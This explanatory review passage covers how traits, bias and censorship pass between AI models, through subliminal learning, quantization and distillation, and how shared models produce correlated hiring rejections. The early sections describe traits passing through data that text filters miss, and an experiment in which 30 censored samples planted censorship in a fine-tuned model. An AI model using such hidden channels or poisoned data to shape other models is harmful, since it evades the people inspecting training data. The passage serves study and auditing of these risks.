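In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested whether a shared starting model is necessary for subliminal learning. They mainly used 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did, and by how many percentage points those students typically exceeded their own matched control.

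| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so it does not require a shared starting model, though sharing one makes the effect much stronger. Some of the largest effects between different Pythia models appeared only after the student had trained long enough to damage its general language ability, which a developer would normally avoid.

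Tang and colleagues also tried a form of distillation in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next tokens. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain, because a teacher with this preference gives words about bears a higher probability even where the text never mentions bears, so a filter that checks only the text would miss the signal. When the researchers excluded animal names from a version of this training, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to a larger one.

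Results differ on whether subliminal learning occurs with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, but Tang and colleagues still found it in Pythia. Other kinds of data may transfer traits to a wider range of models than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that hidden effects in preference data can reach different student models.

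Most of these experiments used animal preferences, which are easy to count, and it is unclear whether a racial or gender bias would transfer as readily. The risk is probably greatest for a company that uses a fine-tuned Qwen model to write training data for another copy of the same model. Inspecting that data, however carefully, would not rule out transfer, so the company would have to test the student model's behaviour.

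### Rounding the weights

Quantization uses no teacher and need not involve any further training. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 3.5 at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so in the simplest method each weight $w$ becomes

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \operatorname{round}(w/s)$$

where $s$ is the gap between neighbouring values. If $s$ is 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3 and one of 0.37 becomes 0.4. Each error is small, but together they can change an answer when two options are almost tied.

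Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compressed each of ten instruction-tuned models in five ways and tested the 50 compressed models on 13 bias benchmarks. Overall bias scores changed significantly in 17.8% of comparisons, or 11.4% after correcting for the number of tests. The changes were about as likely to reduce bias as to increase it.

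Answers to individual questions often changed in opposite directions while the overall score stayed stable. Even where the score had not changed significantly, 13% to 14% of answers switched on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% switched between biased and unbiased in a set of longer conversations. Suppose a model gives 300 biased answers to 1,000 questions. If quantization removes the bias from 100 of them and makes 100 unbiased answers biased, the total is still 300, but a fifth of the answers have changed.

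Answers the model was uncertain about switched 10% to 20% of the time, while confident answers rarely switched. This makes the switching less concerning, because many applications choose each word partly at random, so an answer the model prefers by 51% to 49% would vary between runs anyway. The 21% figure may also be too high, because another model graded the conversations, and only about half of the changes that grader flagged on two similar datasets were real.

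Changes that consistently affect one group are more serious. Across the compressed versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, biased answers on BBQ fell by 10.3 percentage points for short people but rose by 7 for men. Hua and colleagues also report that groups within a single model diverged by up to 33 points, but the two extremes come from different models, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 0.5 billion.

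Milder compression, to 8 bits per weight, significantly changed about 2% of overall scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable. On the conversation test, 4-bit compression moved one Qwen model from fifth-least biased to least biased, so a company that picks the least biased model at full precision and then compresses it may not end up with the least biased compressed model.

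*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) was somewhat more negative, finding that quantization can amplify stereotypes and unfair decisions, particularly when compression is strong, but has less effect on toxicity. The two studies used different models and tests, and neither supports assuming that a compressed model is as fair as the original.

### Political slant in models built on Chinese ones

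Models derived from Chinese open-weight models are a natural test of inheritance, because some of the originals refuse questions about Chinese politics or answer with official slogans that other models rarely use. This behavior probably comes from post-training and is not social bias, so the test concerns what one finished model passes to another.

The best comparison is *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 10,030 English prompts that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 censored, after removing any that three other models treated as harmful. They then gave them to related models.

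| Model | Relation to R1 | Censored answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | The original | 100%, by selection |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| Six smaller Qwen and Llama models | Distilled from R1 by DeepSeek | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| R1-1776 | R1 retrained by Perplexity, an American company | 0% |

R1's 100% censorship rate is partly a result of how the researchers chose the prompts. But when they wrote 2,880 new questions on 96 sensitive topics, R1 still censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 of those topics. The distilled models showed almost none of this censorship, probably because few of the roughly 800,000 training samples contained censored answers.

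Distillation can pass on censorship when the training samples contain it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined set. The model then gave censored answers to 95.5% of 200 other questions about Taiwan and to some questions on other topics. Its mathematical ability changed little.

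A smaller test in 2026 also found no inheritance. CTGT, a company that sells distilled models, trained a student on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher was clearly censored, since in *InfoOps Bench* (2026) it complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts and found that the censorship had not carried over. The test covered only one teacher and one student, and does not establish why the censorship disappeared.

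Retraining was just as effective for R1-1776. Perplexity used 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, which is far more targeted work than most companies would do. This result counts against the House chairmen's claim that every product carries the original model's behaviour. But uncensored answers can still be inaccurate. R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

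Slanted answers are harder to count than refusals, and the evidence that they persist is thin. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models. It found official Chinese narratives to some degree in all ten. The Japanese company Abeja had built its model on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. One of its replies described the model as "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government".

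Colville and colleagues conclude that developers who build on such models often inherit the slant. Their examples show that this can happen, but they asked each question only three times and did not measure how often the original and derived models gave slanted answers. Abeja's model also started from Qwen's weights, so any slant that its further training did not address could remain. A student model that starts from another developer's weights does not inherit slant from its teacher in this direct way.

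The result also depends on where a model is hosted and what language people use with it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions about China differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, but that the answers from a version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The comparison of R1 with its distilled and retrained versions used English prompts, so the derived models could still censor more in Chinese.

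## Correlated outcomes when many applications share a model

A bias can reach many applications without harming the same people in all of them. One company's CV ranker might undervalue older applicants, while another built on the same model undervalues people with employment gaps. The more closely the applications' decisions agree, the more likely it is that the same people lose out in all of them. Researchers have studied this mostly in hiring.

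Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crop if every field grows the same variety. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to cover similar algorithms, such as ones trained on the same data or adapted from the same foundation model. They feared outcome homogenization, in which particular people or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. "Homogenization" here means that applications' outcomes coincide, whereas in the Stanford survey it had meant that applications share models.

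### The arithmetic of rejection everywhere

Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten use the same ranking and cut-off, they reject the same half, so 50% of applicants get ten rejections. Each employer's rejection rate is 50% in both cases, so an auditor who checked one employer at a time could not tell the two situations apart.

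Bommasani and colleagues measure outcome homogenization as the observed rate of failure everywhere, divided by the rate that independent decisions would produce:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ decision-makers fail the person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr(\text{decision-maker } i \text{ fails a person})}$$

Independent employers have an $H$ of 1. The ten identical ones have an $H$ of 0.5/0.5¹⁰, or 512.

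A high $H$ doesn't prove that the employers share a mistake, because accurate employers also agree with each other. Suppose half the applicants are qualified, and each employer rejects 10% of the qualified applicants and accepts 10% of the others. Each employer then rejects half of all applicants.

| Employers' decisions | All applicants with ten rejections | Qualified applicants with ten rejections | $H$ |
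|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Accurate, with independent mistakes | 17% | Almost none | about 180 |
| Accurate, with identical mistakes | 50% | 10% | 512 |

$H$ is about 180 even when accurate employers make independent mistakes, though nearly everyone they all reject is unqualified. If they make identical mistakes, they all reject the same one in ten qualified people. Detecting that harm requires knowing who was qualified, which hiring data seldom records.

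### Whether sharing a model makes outcomes more alike

In one set of experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. They trained some sets of classifiers on the same records and others on different records from the same source. The sets that shared records generally misclassified the same individuals more often, although their error rates were nearly identical. When the researchers used census data and compared racial groups instead of individuals, they found little homogenization. An audit that compares only groups could therefore miss people whom every classifier gets wrong.

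Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. The team built pairs of classifiers that detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Pairs built on CLIP, which matches pictures with text, failed on the same photographs less often than pairs trained from scratch. The team had predicted the opposite. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the classifiers from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

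Homogenization also depended on how developers adapted the shared model. Classifiers that kept CLIP frozen and trained only a final layer had more homogeneous outcomes than fully fine-tuned ones, and the same was true of text classifiers built on RoBERTa. But changing fewer than 0.1% of RoBERTa's weights led to about as much homogenization as fine-tuning all of them, so the number of shared weights doesn't predict homogenization well. Applications that only prompt an assistant share every weight, which makes them more like the frozen models, but the experiments did not test prompting.

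### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

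Models agreed more if they came from the same company, were similar in size or used the same basic architecture. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also had more mistakes in common, even if they differed in company, size and architecture. A company that switches to another leading supplier may therefore get less independent results than it expects.

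A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Comparing errors might help reveal a hidden base model like the one behind Cursor's Composer 2, though close agreement alone would not prove that two models share a base.

Random guessing is a low baseline for comparing models' answers, because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model's overall score of 70% would suggest that the two are both right or both wrong on 58% of questions. The actual figure is about 70%, even if the models make mistakes independently on questions of the same difficulty.

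In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and answer option. On the smaller leaderboard, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some became slightly negative. On the larger one, some excess agreement remained, and the models clustered more by developer and model family than by strength in particular subjects.

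This adjustment can also hide a real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models on their own, the models appeared unrelated, because a question they all miss looks like a hard question. The correlation appeared only as the team added other companies' models. They conclude that the smaller leaderboard is not enough to determine whether its models have more in common than which questions are hard for them.

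A job applicant gets the same result whether ten models share a flaw or the CV is one that any model would misread, but the two problems need different remedies. Using several suppliers helps with a shared flaw if the suppliers' models have different flaws, but it doesn't help with a CV that any model would misread.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate 60 real CVs for 30 real job advertisements. They then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of the CVs were poor matches for the job, so part of the 20% reflects correct agreement among the models.

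### Four million real applications

The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examined a different kind of algorithm. It analysed about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in a role from that of random people in its database. On average, the classifiers recommended 58% of applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

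The researchers applied the test that American regulators use for adverse impact. A position fails if a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Over all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% had one on Asian applicants. These positions drew a disproportionate share of applications. Positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.87% of applications from Black applicants, and those with an adverse impact on Asian applicants received 14.74% of applications from Asian applicants.

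The figures cover only the roughly 40% of applicants who stated their race, and only positions with at least 30 such applicants. They show serious disparities, but not against the same group in every position. Nearly nine-tenths of the positions showed no adverse impact on Black applicants, though some of these may have had too few applicants to detect one.

The evidence on individuals is closer to the original worry. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for rejection every time, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The observed rates were also significantly higher than the researchers' own baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate.

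A few classifiers served more than one company, but hardly any applicants encountered the same classifier at two employers. Correlated outcomes probably arose more often because different classifiers scored the same gameplay. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so one poor session could count against them in every application for most of a year.

The team also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the classifiers to see how they would have fared elsewhere. Every applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations, but people don't apply for every job. If they applied only for positions similar to those they had sought, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

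These classifiers shared a vendor, a method and the applicants' game results, but they were not language models and did not share a base model. The study is strong evidence that different algorithms from one vendor can repeatedly reject the same people, but it does not estimate how often two CV rankers built on Qwen would do so. The researchers also had no separate measure of applicants' ability, so they could not tell how many of the 4% would have done the jobs well.

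### Whether human employers would do better

Human recruiters also share prejudices and often agree about who is well qualified, so some people would be rejected everywhere even without an algorithm. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. In that data, the rate of total rejection was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce.

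The CV experiment makes human employers look more varied in their choices than they probably are. The economists designed the CVs to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to favour the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and accurate recruiters would agree about many of them. Some of the 108 companies probably used screening algorithms too, so the experiment doesn't isolate human judgement.

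Racial prejudice in hiring appears to vary between companies. *Picking on the Same Person* cites research finding that 21% of companies were responsible for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. Someone who meets a prejudiced recruiter at one company may meet a fairer one at the next. If all the companies switched to a single biased model, that second chance could disappear. But a mildly biased model could still be fairer to people applying to the worst companies, even if it made the others slightly less fair.

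### Exclusion rates across ten language models

In *Monocultural Biases* (September 2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona tested whether ten open-weight language models, each from a different developer, exclude the same groups. They ran every model before and after post-training. They generated job vacancies in 76 occupations, gave the models two applicants for each, and asked which one to interview. They then changed one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age, and kept everything else the same.

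An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If each model's preference were a coin toss, this would happen to about 1% of applicants. The actual rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones.

To separate agreement about qualifications from shared prejudice, the researchers averaged each applicant's results over all versions with different names and ages. With post-training, the correlation between two models' averages rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. Most of the increase in exclusion therefore came from greater agreement about the applicants' skills and experience. The models could still be wrong about who was better qualified, because the study judged this by how closely the wording of an applicant's profile matched the vacancy.

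Shared prejudice does explain the differences between groups, since the applicants were otherwise identical. Across combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% in the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% after post-training. Post-training widened the gap in percentage points, although the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest fell from nearly three to less than two. Age mattered most, with the post-trained models excluding 20.1% of applicants whose graduation dates suggested they were at least 45 and 14.5% of those who appeared to be 35 or younger.

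Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training. In OLMo 3, for which the team could test the intermediate stages, the penalty for age doubled from about 5 to 10 percentage points during the first stage of post-training. So at least some of this shared bias came from post-training rather than the base models. The models shared it despite having separate base models, perhaps because developers use similar data and methods in post-training.

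The size of the effect depended heavily on the question. When Bone and colleagues had the models rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates were below 1% for the base models and between 47% and 55% for the post-trained ones, depending on the group, with older applicants again doing worst. The 17.3% is therefore useful for comparing models before and after post-training, but it doesn't estimate how many people real employers would exclude.

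### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual arithmetic overlooks how people who fail every employer's first screening can still get jobs. Suppose 1,000 people apply to ten employers with 50 jobs each. If every job gets filled, 500 people find work whether or not the employers share a ranking. Someone who narrowly misses a job at the first employer may be the best remaining candidate at the second. A shared ranking changes who goes without a job but doesn't necessarily increase the number of people who do.

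Kim and colleagues simulated such a market, with 60 applicants and 30 employers who had one job each, and found some benefits for applicants. When all the employers used the same language model, the people who found work got jobs they liked more, because those with high scores received many offers and could choose. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely, which helps people who don't have time to apply everywhere. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to find work as those who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

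In the simulations with language models, employers did worst when they all used the same model, hiring fewer of the applicants whom human raters had judged best. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies. Those models made correlated mistakes, but they were accurate enough to make up for it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can worsen hiring even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. Suppose two employers have one job each, and three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 points to whoever hires them. Each employer's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, while a shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under a standard model of ranking errors, each employer gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the best candidate gets neither job 12.6% of the time. That falls to 11.6%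 if both use their own rankings, because a second independent ranking gives a good candidate another chance.

In this example, the expected total value of the two hires falls only slightly, from 4.48 to 4.47 points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on such losses in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

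Particular groups can be harmed even when the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept this but argue that separate algorithms could be just as bad. If nothing is known about the algorithms, any given group is as likely to get no jobs under one shared ranking as under many separate ones. A single biased ranking may put a whole group last, which a single fair ranking won't do, but with several fair rankings every member of a group could still narrowly miss each job. They add that one shared algorithm may be easier to audit and correct.

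That argument is weaker when something is known about the biases. If a base model is biased against older people and the bias survives adaptation, every ranker built on it will tend to rank older applicants lower. Bone and colleagues' results suggest that rankers built on different models may do so too. Filling every job would not protect older applicants, because employers would fill the jobs with younger ones.

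Many decisions also have no fixed number of places. A bank can lend to everyone who passes its credit check, and a website can publish every harmless comment. In these cases, rejecting one person doesn't create an opening for another, so the original arithmetic applies. If ten websites used filters that treated the word "gay" as toxic, as one classifier built on RoBERTa did, all ten could block the same harmless comment.
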